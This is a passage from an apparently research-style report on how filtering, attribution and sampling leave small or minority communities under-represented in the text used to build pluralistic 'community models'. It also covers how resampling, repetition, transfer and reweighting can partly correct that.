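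The alternative is to label individual users or posts with a classifier, which gets harder as the group gets smaller. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of a group's members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the group makes up 30% of a forum, then among 1,000 users the classifier flags 270 members and 35 outsiders, so 89% of the flagged users belong to the group and their posts form a usable corpus. If the group makes up 1%, the classifier flags nine members and about 50 outsiders, so only 15% belong and the corpus is mostly other people's writing.

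Real classifiers are often less accurate than this one. When Shi and colleagues built CultureBank, the classifier that picked out comments about culture was right on 79 of 100 test examples. It only had to recognise a topic. Recognising that a comment about bus fares came from a Pentecostal or a carer is much harder, because the comment may give no hint of who wrote it.

Keywords have a related weakness. A search for a movement's vocabulary finds posts in which members discuss the movement, but a community model is supposed to comment on anything. A corpus of MAHA posts about seed oils would contain little about how the same people view immigration or schools. Forum labels work somewhat better, at least in forums where people also chat about other things.

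### Cleaning

Developers have good reason to clean text. Raw web pages include spam, pornography, menus, error messages and abuse, and a model trained on them can reproduce all of it. A community model that insults people in a group's name can also harm that group. Feng and colleagues removed probable hate speech to avoid creating hateful models.

Cleaning affects a community model twice, because developers filter the pretraining corpus and researchers later filter the community's own. Four kinds of filter are common:

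- **Language identification** estimates from short sequences of letters which language a text is in, and drops it if the probability of the wanted language is too low.
- **Quality classifiers** score how closely a text resembles examples that somebody chose as good writing, such as Wikipedia articles and published books.
- **Blocklists** remove any document that contains a word on a list.
- **Toxicity filters** estimate how likely readers are to find a text abusive, and drop it above a threshold.

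Language identification works best on standard spelling in a single language, but many people don't write that way. All the participants in the Pakistani workshops wrote everyday messages in Urdu using Roman letters instead of Urdu script. Tamazight speakers in Morocco frequently mix in Darija, the local Arabic, and those in the diaspora borrow from the languages of the countries where they live. A tool trained mostly on the standard form may assign such a message to the wrong language or give every language a low score, and the filter discards it in either case.

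The threshold for identifying a document's language affects how much text is discarded. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from several open training corpora and kept those that a common tool rated above 0.7 for English. Their samples from the four pretraining corpora ended up 3% to 13% smaller than planned. Most of the discarded text was presumably in other languages, but some may have been English that the tool didn't recognise.

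In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and tested whose sites ten language and quality filters would remove. The language filters missed English pages from some parts of the world more often than others. Some quality classifiers selected largely by topic, so whether a site was kept depended on its owner's occupation or interests as well as on how well it was written.

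Gururangan and colleagues (2022) had already examined quality filtering in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, using articles from American high school newspapers. They rebuilt the kind of classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which separates Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from ordinary web text. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. On other texts, the classifier's scores did not follow factual accuracy or literary acclaim, so it seems to have been measuring mainly style rather than the quality of the writing.

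Blocklists are cruder, and the evidence against them is clearer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus whose makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The researchers recovered the deleted pages and used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The exact percentages are uncertain because the dialect labels are estimates, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between African American and white-aligned English.

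The blocklist also removed text in which people described themselves. Pages that mentioned words such as "gay" and "lesbian" were among the most likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the deleted pages for each word and found that 36% of the "gay" pages and 22% of the "lesbian" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. A blocklist cannot distinguish an insult from the same word used by the people it was meant to insult, and a community that has reclaimed such a word will use it often. Such a filter would therefore remove much more of the text from a gay forum than from a gardening forum.

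Toxicity classifiers assess whole sentences, which should make them more accurate, but they are trained on flawed human judgments. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on popular collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others.

CultureBank used a strict version of this filter. Shi and colleagues ran its contents through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 in categories such as toxicity, profanity and insult, and removed whatever scored above 0.2. A score of 0.2 means that roughly one reader in five would object. They then trained a second classifier on 800 examples to catch subtler cases. Because it was right 77% of the time on a small test set, they used it and a list of keywords only to flag entries, and decided by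 hand which ones to delete. The manual check was sensible, but it apparently came too late for entries already removed because of their Perspective scores. A custom that involves swearing, or a complaint about how another group behaves, could easily score above 0.2.

Filtering may also be one reason why the six comments on 4chan in *Modular Pluralism* were all so moderate, since three of the models had learned from the filtered Reddit text. But *Modular Pluralism* also started from a model trained to follow instructions politely, so it is hard to say how much the filter contributed.

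More reassuringly, recent evidence suggests that cleaning has little overall effect on the political balance of a corpus. Ceron and colleagues estimated the political stance of documents in differently curated corpora and found similar positions on eight policy issues. OLMo 3, an open model, allows a fairly direct comparison because its developers trained it first on a broad corpus and then on a more heavily filtered one. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad corpus and by 1.66 to 1 in the filtered one.

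This is consistent with the older studies, because a filter can remove 42% of one dialect and leave the balance between left and right almost the same if that dialect is a tiny part of the corpus. The filters may do little harm to a pool built on left and right, but nobody should assume the same of a pool meant to include speakers of a minority dialect without checking.

### One million people, step by step

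The table shows how the losses combine for a hypothetical group of a million people in a low-income country. The first rate is ITU's figure for such countries, and the last is the share of African American English pages that passed the C4 blocklist. The other three rates are guesses, as is the figure of 1,000 words a year for each person who posts.

| Step | Share kept | What remains |
|---|---|---|
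| Online | 32% | 320,000 people |
| Posts in public | 20% | 64,000 people, who write 64 million words |
| Researchers can obtain it | 25% | 16 million words |
| Researchers can attribute it | 10% | 1.6 million words |
| Survives cleaning | 58% | 928,000 words |

The group ends up with less than 1% as much text as CommunityLM used to train each party's model. No single step looks like enough to exclude the group, and nobody decided to exclude it. If its members post as unequally as Reddit users do, 84% of the words from the second step come from 12,800 people, or 1.3% of the group.

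Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the corpus. Raising attribution from 10% to 20% would help as much as raising internet use from 32% to 64%, and a research team might manage the first, though relaxing its criteria will let in more outsiders. Better cleaning can add less, since even a filter that kept everything worth keeping would raise the total to at most 1.6 million words. Researchers have studied filters carefully, partly because they can rerun them on the same text, but a group like this one loses most of its words at other stages.

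The rates would not be independent in practice. Posts in English on a large public forum are likely to get through steps two to five, while voice messages in a local language have a poor chance at nearly all of them. The remaining words would then come disproportionately from members who resemble the platform's other users.

Even a large group's words can be lost before training. Pashto has 60 to 80 million speakers in Afghanistan, Pakistan and the diaspora. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that until recently no open collection of recorded Pashto was large enough to train a competitive speech recogniser, so researchers had no good way to turn speech into text. In informal writing, people routinely drop or replace the eight Pashto consonants missing from Arabic and Persian keyboards, so a language filter that expects standard spelling could fail to recognise the text as Pashto. A corpus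 drawn from published books and news would mostly represent authors and journalists.

By contrast, posts from the Reddit forum CoronavirusDownunder, where people discussed the pandemic in Australia, were easy to collect. Members wrote publicly in English, Pushshift archived the forum, and the forum's name identifies the group and the topic. The study of pandemic misinformation collected 60,543 posts from it. Even if a different person wrote each post, the forum had only about one contributor for every thousand Pashto speakers, yet a researcher could start fine-tuning a model on the posts immediately.

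## What happens to answers when a community is missing or thinly recorded

A group whose words never reach a training corpus may still get decent answers. The main model may have learned about the group in pretraining, or the group may happen to agree with communities that do have a model. Several tests compare answers for well-recorded and poorly recorded groups, and most show worse answers for the poorly recorded ones. The reason is less clear, and nearly all the tests used language models from 2023 to 2025.

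### National surveys

The most direct comparison is in *Modular Pluralism*. Feng and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion polls, and asked the main model to answer each question for a particular country. They then compared the probability it gave each answer with the share of people in that country who had chosen it. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the survey's distribution of answers, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, the distance is

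√(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)),

which is 0 when the distributions are identical. If a survey split evenly between two answers and a model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance would be 0.32 or 0.38, depending on the base of the logarithm.

The researchers tried the default pool of six partisan models with LLaMA2-13B and ChatGPT, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Averaged over these four settings, the pool reduced the distance by 25.8% for the United States and by 9.3% for Nigeria. The table shows the same average for all seven countries.

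| Country | Distance without the pool | Distance with the pool | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.329 | 0.243 | 26% |
| France | 0.349 | 0.267 | 23% |
| Germany | 0.348 | 0.269 | 22% |
| Japan | 0.369 | 0.293 | 20% |
| India | 0.349 | 0.277 | 19% |
| Argentina | 0.353 | 0.289 | 17% |
| Nigeria | 0.336 | 0.299 | 9% |

We would expect roughly this order from a pool trained on American news and mostly American forums. Language doesn't explain the order, since English is Nigeria's official language. Surprisingly, the main models on their own were almost as close to Nigerians as to Americans. The gap was 0.007 without the pool and 0.056 with it, so most of the American advantage in this test came from the pool.

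With the base version of LLaMA2-13B, the pool made the answers for Nigeria worse, raising the distance from 0.274 to 0.296. A prompt that named the country and asked for diverse values, without the pool, had lowered it to 0.260. In the other three settings, the pool improved the answers for Nigeria by 4% to 24%.

The 24% came from the tuned version of ChatGPT, which tended to put most of its probability on one answer. Averaging over six comments spreads the probability out, which brings an overconfident model closer to almost any survey, regardless of the comments' content. Some of Nigeria's improvement may therefore depend little on which communities were in the pool.

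Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, repeated the comparison with four other main models and all 131 countries in the collection. With three of them, the pool reduced the distance by 9% to 19% compared with just naming the country. With the fourth, Mistral-7B, which also underlies the community models, the distance rose slightly, from 0.322 to 0.329. That overlap may be a coincidence, but it suggests that part of the benefit with the other three comes from consulting a second model, regardless of the communities it learned from.

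### Steering toward American groups

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the pool helps a main model answer as a member of a given group would. They used American survey questions and told the model, for example, which party it supported. They counted an answer as correct if the model's most probable option was also the group's most common answer.

For the tuned main models, the pool's relative improvement over the best alternative method was 12.8% for political party, compared with 8.9% overall. The corpora divide people by their politics, but the larger gain for party is only weak evidence that the choice of corpora decides which groups benefit. Political ideology is at least as close to the pool's left, center and right as party is, yet the improvement there was only about 6%, less than for sex or income. Race improved least, by about 3%, and with LLaMA2-13B the pool did slightly worse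 on race than a prompt asking for diverse perspectives.

### A political pool on health questions

If the choice of communities matters, a pool of communities chosen for their politics should do badly on questions where people disagree for other reasons. Shetty and colleagues tested this on health. To test value coverage, they used 1,649 situations, each with about seven relevant values. For abstaining from vaccination, the values include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.

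With all eight tuned main models, a plain request for diverse perspectives gave better coverage than the pool did. Among the base versions, the pool did better only with LLaMA3-8B, by 4 points, and ChatGPT, by 1 point.

A pool of political communities will probably struggle with the question of whether to donate a kidney, because a pool adds range only if its communities disagree about the question. Left-leaning and right-leaning newsrooms disagree about vaccine mandates and who should pay for health care, but a decision about donating a kidney is more likely to depend on what a person's religion teaches about the body, what they owe a sick relative and how much they trust surgeons. Supporters of the same party differ on all of these, and the news corpora probably contain little about them because they cover only US politics. A community model without relevant training text tends to rely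 on what it learned before fine-tuning, so all six models are likely to give similar advice.

Shetty and colleagues give an example in which someone considers donating a kidney despite having only one. The pool's answer recommends seeking professional medical advice and considering one's own health. The answer to the plain request also mentions access to health care, and cultural and religious beliefs that make donation taboo.

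The missing communities are only part of the problem, though. The six comments together covered 47.8% of the values, so they missed about half. The tuned models' final answers covered only 15% to 25%, so the main model left out around half or more of the values the comments had covered. The measure also favours long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to mention a value. ChatGPT's answers averaged five sentences with the pool and nearly twelve with the plain request.

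Changing the list of communities made little difference to the comments. The culture models' comments covered about as many values as the partisan models' comments, and six of the role-playing agents covered 44.2% of the values. All of these ran on versions of Mistral-7B. The health information already in that model may have limited coverage more than the choice of communities did.

### Small forums and rarely mentioned customs

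National surveys provide little information about small communities, which have less text and usually no pollster. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) assembled 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit forums and used them to test 17 models, none of which was a community model. Each model received a written profile of the forum and, in the main task, had to pick the reply the forum's members liked best. With four options on average, guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 40%, GPT-4o scored 39% and the weakest scored 30%.

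Lin and Wei found that accuracy was high for forums with many subscribers and dropped significantly for the many forums with few. There are fewer than two items per forum, so the results show a trend across forums but almost nothing about any particular one.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern for cultural customs. They turned each of the 1,169 CultureBank descriptors they had set aside into a question a client might ask. For the custom of not tipping in Japan, for example, the client asks which gesture means "thank you" there. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's answer implied the custom.

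GPT-4's answers scored 75.8 on customs supported by more than 50 comments, 67.9 on those with 20 to 50 comments, and 65.0 on those with 20 or fewer. The scores of all eight other models followed the same order. But the best-supported category contains only 70 customs. Comments are also counted per custom, not per community, so a little-discussed American habit falls in the lowest category even though Americans are the best-recorded group. A custom that only five people mentioned is also more likely to be a misunderstanding, and in that case leaving it out of an answer is not an error.

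Before fine-tuning on the descriptors, the model Mixtral scored 7.6 points higher on the best-supported customs than on the least-supported ones. After two rounds of training, the gap was 4.3 points, because its score rose 1.8 points on the least-supported customs and fell 1.5 on the best-supported ones. Training on even a thin record therefore seems worthwhile.

### Which absences cost most

Leaving a group out of a pool distorts the pool's average most when the group is large or unusual. Studies of Reddit classifiers give some idea of which communities are unusual enough to need their own model, because they compare a local model with a shared one across many communities. This evidence is indirect, since the classifiers predict votes or identify users and don't write answers.

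In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) used 11 million posts from 100 forums to predict which posts would get a high score. They trained one global classifier on all the forums and a local classifier for each forum. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring post above one chosen randomly from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. The global classifier reached 0.654, and the local ones averaged 0.726.

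The average hides large differences. In the ten forums that gained most, the local classifier was better by 0.10 to 0.23, and in the ten that lost most, it was worse by 0.10 to 0.17. Goyal and colleagues suspected that the first ten had more distinctive language. To check, they converted 2,000 posts per forum into lists of numbers that represent meaning, averaged them into a vector μₛ, and compared it with the average μ for all forums:

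dₛ = 1 − (μₛ · μ) / (|μₛ| |μ|).

A forum whose posts resemble the overall average has a distance near 0. The average distance was 0.393 for the ten largest gains and 0.257 for the ten largest losses (p = 0.029).

The forums that gained include r/nosleep, where people post horror stories, and r/DnD, for players of Dungeons & Dragons. Many that lost are for memes or pictures, such as r/PrequelMemes and r/selfie. A text-only classifier can't process the images people are voting on there, so ordinary language may not fully explain why the local version did badly. The test also leaves out the 80 forums in between.

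The gains were much smaller in a study that gave every community the same amount of text. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 comments from each of 15 forums and predicted which comments members had voted up. Local training raised the AUC by 0.04 for the simplest method and by only 0.01 for the other three. Training on such comments at all made a bigger difference. The best of the trained classifiers reached 0.74, while prompting GPT-4o reached at most 0.62, even when the prompt included a description of the forum and the comment being replied to.

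With the simplest prompts, the untrained models rejected over 80% of the comments that members had valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected inside jokes, short witty replies and casual swearing. A main model that made the same errors would probably make a community missing from its training text sound more earnest and polite than it is.

A group can also have plenty of text and still be poorly recorded if all of it comes from one place. In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise people who had commented in r/conspiracy from their writing in 22 large mainstream forums, on subjects such as food, music and science. Classifiers trained separately for each forum had a median accuracy of 87%. A single classifier for all the forums reached 76%, and the separate ones were 2.5 to 17 percentage points more accurate. These users evidently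 write differently from others across the forums, but the differences vary by forum. A community model trained only on r/conspiracy would learn how they talk to each other there and might poorly represent how they discuss anything else.

None of these studies measures how distinctive a community's opinions are, which matters more for a pluralistic answer than how distinctive its language is. People who write horror stories may have average views on taxes, while a religious minority may write ordinary English but disagree with nearly everyone about organ donation. Leaving out such a minority probably hurts answers most if the main model also learned little about it in pretraining. Leaving out a forum with its own slang but ordinary views should matter much less, except to a user who asks for an answer in that forum's voice.

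### Whether missing text is the cause

The best evidence that a missing corpus causes worse answers is an experiment in which Feng and colleagues added one. Adding the African culture model to their default pool reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average, and adding the Asian model reduced it by 5.2% for Japan and India. In both cases the match with unrelated countries held up. The main models and the questions were the same before and after, so differences in pretraining can't explain the change. But the effect is modest. A reduction of 6.7% would take Nigeria's average in the table from 0.299 to about 0.279 and close roughly a third of the gap with the United States.

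In the same experiments, though, ChatGPT matched the international surveys slightly less well when the researchers replaced all six partisan models with the continent models. The distance rose from 0.316 to 0.322. It was lowest, at 0.300, when they used both sets together. A list of communities that looks more suitable can therefore produce a worse match, perhaps because short descriptions of customs teach a model little about opinions. The combined set also had more models, which may itself have improved the match.

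The slopes by size are weaker evidence, because small communities differ from large ones in more than the amount of text available for fine-tuning. Popular forums have also contributed more to the pretraining corpus. In one task, Lin and Wei asked models to identify which forum a discussion came from, using its text and pattern of votes. Without the votes, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. The models could mostly recognise forums from topic and wording, possibly because they had seen similar threads in pretraining. If that familiarity also helps them predict what members like, popular forums have an advantage before anyone fine-tunes a community model.

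The same is true of countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A main model this inaccurate about a country may also misinterpret a comment from a more accurate community model.

Votes are also a less reliable guide to preferences in small forums. Suppose the most popular reply in a large forum has 600 votes and the next has 500. In a small forum the figures might be six and five, and two people with a different opinion would reverse the order. Even a model that understood both communities perfectly would score lower on the small one. Lin and Wei smoothed their vote estimates to reduce this problem, but smoothing can't recover preferences that too few people expressed.

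*VASTU* avoids some of these difficulties because it took the same number of comments from every forum. Even so, political forums were the easiest to predict for every type of model, while science forums were the hardest for the trained classifiers and gaming forums were the hardest for the prompted models. Some communities are harder to learn than others, and more text may not change that.

A community with no model in the pool can still appear in the answer, because the main model adds about a third of the sentences itself. In *Modular Pluralism*, the stronger main models added more than the weaker ones. But this only helps if the main model learned the community's views in pretraining, and the communities with the least text for fine-tuning often have the least pretraining text too.

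Even a model built for one group may not answer as its members would. In experiments for *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset of values, researchers fine-tuned separate models for different countries. Each model moved closer to its target country, but the variation among the models was only about 18% of the variation among the countries. Most of the models' similarity presumably came from the model they all started from.

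All of these tests cover only groups that somebody has recorded, and better statistics can't remove that limit. GlobalOpinionQA includes a country if pollsters have worked there, and its national figures don't show minorities within each country separately. CommunityBench uses only posts with at least ten comments, and CultureBank includes only customs described in at least five comments. Wu and Bodhwani cite a review of 105 cultural alignment benchmarks that found 97.1% focused on majorities.

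Existing benchmarks can't show whether unrecorded groups get the worst answers of all, because a group without posts, comments or polls has no recorded answers to compare with a model's. If the slope continues, they would, and that may well be the case. But the slope could also level off if the main models treat all unfamiliar groups in much the same way, and a group with ordinary views might get fairly accurate answers by default.

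## What resampling and reweighting can correct

A team that knows its pool of training text is lopsided can try to correct it using the text it already has. It can discard text from large communities, sample small ones more often, or change how much weight a community or person gets. Each of these methods fixes part of the problem and is cheaper than collecting new text. But they can only use what people have already posted, which limits how much they can help an under-recorded group.

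### Cutting the larger corpus down

The simplest correction is to discard text from the larger group until the corpora match, as the makers of the partisan tweet and news corpora did. The cost depends on how quickly a model's errors fall as it gets more text. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied this with classifiers and modelled the error for a group g as

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ,

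where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The floor δ is the error that remains however much data there is, and experiments supply the other constants. The first term therefore depends on the group's own data and the second on everyone's.

The researchers fitted the formula to five datasets and got values of p from about 0.02 to 0.54. If p is 0.5, cutting a corpus by 37%, as Jiang and colleagues did with the Democratic tweets, raises the own-data term by 26%. Cutting 5 million posts to 5,000 multiplies it by about 32. So this correction is reasonable when the smaller corpus is still large, but very wasteful otherwise.

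Cutting the larger community's text also does nothing for the smaller community if each has its own model. The smaller community's model is trained on the same text as before, while the larger community's model gets worse. This helps a researcher compare the two models, because the amount of text can no longer explain a difference between their answers, but it doesn't help users. Cutting is more useful for a single model trained on text from all the communities, where it keeps the largest from dominating.

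### Drawing small corpora more often

A shared model can also keep all its text and see the small corpora more often. If corpus i has n_i posts, a common rule draws from it with probability

p_i = n_i^a / Σ n_j^a.

When the exponent a is 1, each corpus is sampled in proportion to its size, and when a is 0, all corpora are sampled equally. Developers of multilingual models have used this rule for years because their corpora are so unequal. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that one widely used collection had 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. Two well-known models, XLM-R and mT5, were trained with a at about 0.3.

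The table applies the rule to three invented communities with 5,000,000, 500,000 and 5,000 posts, over 5.5 million draws. The last column shows an alternative from Chung and colleagues, which splits the draws equally but uses each corpus at most a fixed number of times, here 20.

| Posts in corpus | Share at a = 1 | Share at a = 0.3 | Times the model sees each post at a = 0.3 | Share with a cap of 20 |
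|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 90.8% | 61.5% | 0.7 | 49.1% |
| 500,000 | 9.1% | 30.8% | 3.4 | 49.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.09% | 7.7% | 85 | 1.8% |

Lowering the exponent to 0.3 gives the smallest community 85 times its natural share, but only by showing the model the same 5,000 posts about 85 times each. The cap prevents this repetition but leaves the community with a much smaller share. In tests by Chung and colleagues, the capped method did better than the exponent rule.

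An exponent of 0.3 is mostly a convention, but a formula from Rolf and colleagues gives some basis for choosing an exponent. It gives the mix of fresh data that minimises average error over a whole population. If groups are equally hard to learn, each should supply data in proportion to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. So even someone who cares only about average accuracy has a reason to over-represent small groups. The fitted values of p imply exponents between 0.65 and 0.98, though, which keep the mix much closer to natural shares than 0.3 does. Anyone who cares most about the worst-served group would want more over-representation than minimising average error requires.

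When each community has its own model, there is no mixture to sample from, but the same problem arises in choosing how many passes to make over each corpus. *Modular Pluralism* trains each model for one pass. A community with 5,000 posts would give its model 5,000 examples, and training for longer would mean repeating them.

### What repeated posts are worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to nine billion parameters, to find out how much repetition helps. Up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. Their largest model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. (The loss is the average penalty for poor predictions on text held back from training.) They summarised the results as

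D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* came out at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique text and sixteen passes 10.5 times. However many passes follow, the value never exceeds 16 times the unique text.

For the community with 5,000 posts, 85 passes use about 425,000 draws but help training only as much as roughly 80,000 fresh posts would. The other 345,000 draws add nothing, and a shared model could have been trained on new text instead.

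Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra repeats are useless at worst, when in practice they can do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the loss of models trained for 44 passes started to rise partway through training. A model overfits when it memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. Chung and colleagues found no overfitting to Yoruba in a fairly large model, weak overfitting in a bigger one and conspicuous overfitting in the biggest. They also cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times could do as much damage as halving the size of the model. The example in the table is close to this, with 0.09% of the posts appearing 85 times. A model that memorises posts may also reproduce them, which is a particular risk in a small community, where others could recognise the writer from a sentence or two.

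More recent work suggests that a small corpus can be repeated more times if the model also trains on plenty of other text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments mixing a scarce source, such as German, Swahili or mathematical web pages, with abundant general text. The best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20, because the fresh general text delayed overfitting. This favours a shared model over a separate one for each community, at least for the smallest communities.

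The best number of repetitions also depends on the size of the model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) found that on a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 repetitions beat eight for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million parameters, eight clearly beat 16 and needed half as much training. A team therefore can't tune the number on a small model and assume it will hold for a large one.

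Multilingual studies report similar results. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili once training had repeated their text many times. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that predictions for a larger model became much more accurate once the formula used to make them distinguished unique text from total text.

These results are hard to apply to a community with 5,000 posts. If the posts were as long as the entries in the partisan Reddit corpora, they would total about 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, while the smallest scarce source that Sedova and colleagues tried had 10 million. They also trained their models from scratch, whereas a community model starts from one that already writes fluent English and may need much less text. But their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a 7B model would probably memorise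 a small corpus faster. None of these experiments fine-tuned a model of that size on a few thousand posts, so 15 to 20 passes is a generous guess at the limit.

Repetition also cannot add information that the corpus lacks. If members never wrote about organ donation in their 5,000 posts, the model learns nothing about their views on it from the 85th reading. Repetition also amplifies the effect of text attributed to the wrong group. Chung and colleagues note that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in a popular multilingual corpus were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. Sampling such a corpus more often mostly gives the model more of the wrong text. The same would happen with a small community's corpus if the classifier used to build it let in many outsiders.

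Widening a narrow corpus sometimes works better than repeating it. When Sedova and colleagues filtered web pages by quality, training on a broad band of good pages eventually gave a lower loss (2.33) than repeating the top 1% (2.80). A team could similarly include text from people who probably belong to a community as well as those who certainly do. But the comparison is imperfect, because a model learns roughly the same thing from a slightly worse web page, while it may learn the opposite opinion from an outsider's post.

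### Borrowing from larger groups

A small group may need little text of its own if a model can learn most of what matters from everyone else's. Rolf and colleagues describe a favourable case in which two groups' answers differ only by a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. Data from both groups then help to estimate the shared pattern, and the small group's own data are needed only to estimate the size of the gap. By their formula, estimating the gap from 100 examples raises the group's error only about 1% above the unavoidable noise. A community that reasons about medical risks much as others do, but is always somewhat more cautious, would be close to this case.

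In one dataset, the researchers predicted the ratings in book reviews from the text, with history and fantasy as the groups. According to their fitted formula, the error for history books depends much more on the total number of reviews than on the number of history reviews. Increasing the total from 5,000 to 50,000 lowers the error by about 0.15 stars. Increasing the history reviews from 2,500 to 25,000 lowers the term for the group's own data by only 0.002. The researchers warn against taking such estimates literally. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the result was the reverse, and examples from the other group had almost no effect.

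*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) likewise finds that the amount of data from a subgroup is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. It proposes a way to predict which case applies, based on how separate the groups are in a model's internal representations. A team could run this check before it spends money on rebalancing. However, the paper warns that estimates from small samples are unreliable and that people could misuse the result to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

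Reweighting examples helps less than having the right ones. Importance weighting multiplies each example by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 0.1% of the data, each of its examples counts 100 times, including any that contain mistakes or odd remarks. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting could help when a group had very little data, but less than a well-allocated training set did. On the book reviews, the only text among their five datasets, reweighting made the results worse.

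The most encouraging evidence on language models comes from Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*. They trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with and without English. Adding English improved the prediction of Arabic text as much as having two to three times the unique Arabic text would have. On school science questions in Arabic, the gain was equivalent to having two to 13 times the unique Arabic text. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), which covers a later stage of training, adding more languages also helped, especially for languages with little text.

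Some languages benefit much less than others from multilingual training. Longpre and colleagues measured or estimated how 38 languages affect one another in training. In their main comparison, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and pairs that shared a script did better than pairs that didn't. But Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with all the other languages. So Pashto, which loses so much text before training, may also gain little from text in other languages.

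A pluralistic system faces a more basic difficulty, because transfer from a larger group is most useful where the groups agree, while a pool exists for the questions on which they disagree. The science questions have the same correct answers in Arabic as in English, and so do the mathematical problems in *English is Not All You Need*, so the knowledge a model picks up from the larger group is what the smaller group needs. Opinions on organ donation, however, can differ between communities. A model can learn from the majority how people discuss the subject, but if it also learns their conclusions, the small community's model will sound right but give the majority's answer.

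### Changing the weights of communities

The corrections so far change the models, but a system can also leave the models unchanged and weight them differently. In the distributional mode of *Modular Pluralism*, these weights, wᵢ, are equal by default. The paper suggests setting them by population, for example by the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Reweighting completely corrects errors that come from counting groups in the wrong proportions. Suppose 70% of a population belongs to a group whose members would say yes with probability 0.8, and the other 30% to a group whose members would say yes with probability 0.3. Weighting the two groups equally gives an overall estimate of 0.55, while weighting them by size gives the correct figure of 0.65. The correction requires no training.

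Reweighting requires knowing each community's share of the population, which corpora can't supply because a group's share of the posts is not its share of the people. The communities should also not overlap. The default pool has one model for left-leaning news and another for left-leaning Reddit, and many people belong to both audiences. A team can use party registration to set the combined weight of the two models, but not to divide that weight between them.

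Weights can't bring in a group without a model. The rule from the 4chan example, that the error is the missing group's share times its distance from the system's average, holds in general. Let m be the share of the population that has no model. Let A be the average answer of the included groups, weighted by their sizes, and B the answer of the missing group. The true figure for the population is

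T = (1 − m)A + mB.

A system with perfect models and perfect weights produces A, so its error is

A − T = A − (1 − m)A − mB = m(A − B).

The result holds for each answer option separately. If 15% of the population has no model and its answer is 0.4 away from the others', the average is wrong by 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. Most people would accept that error in a survey, but a member of the missing group who asks what people like them think gets an answer that is wrong by the full 0.4. A benchmark that scores only national averages would measure only the 0.06 error.

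Weights chosen to cancel the error from a missing group on one question can increase the error on another. Suppose three included groups of equal size say yes with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while the missing 15% of the population would say yes with probability 0.2. Equal weights give 0.6, but the true figure is 0.54. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give exactly 0.54. On the next question, the three groups might answer the same way while everyone in the missing group says yes, which makes the true figure 0.66. The adjusted weights still give 0.54, an error of 0.12, which is twice the error from equal weights. A team would need new weights for every question, and it would have to know the missing group's answer already to find them.

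The weights also don't affect Overton or steerable answers. A developer could tell the main model to give larger groups more space in an Overton answer, but that would hardly help a small group whose view the summary leaves out.

### Reweighting people within a community

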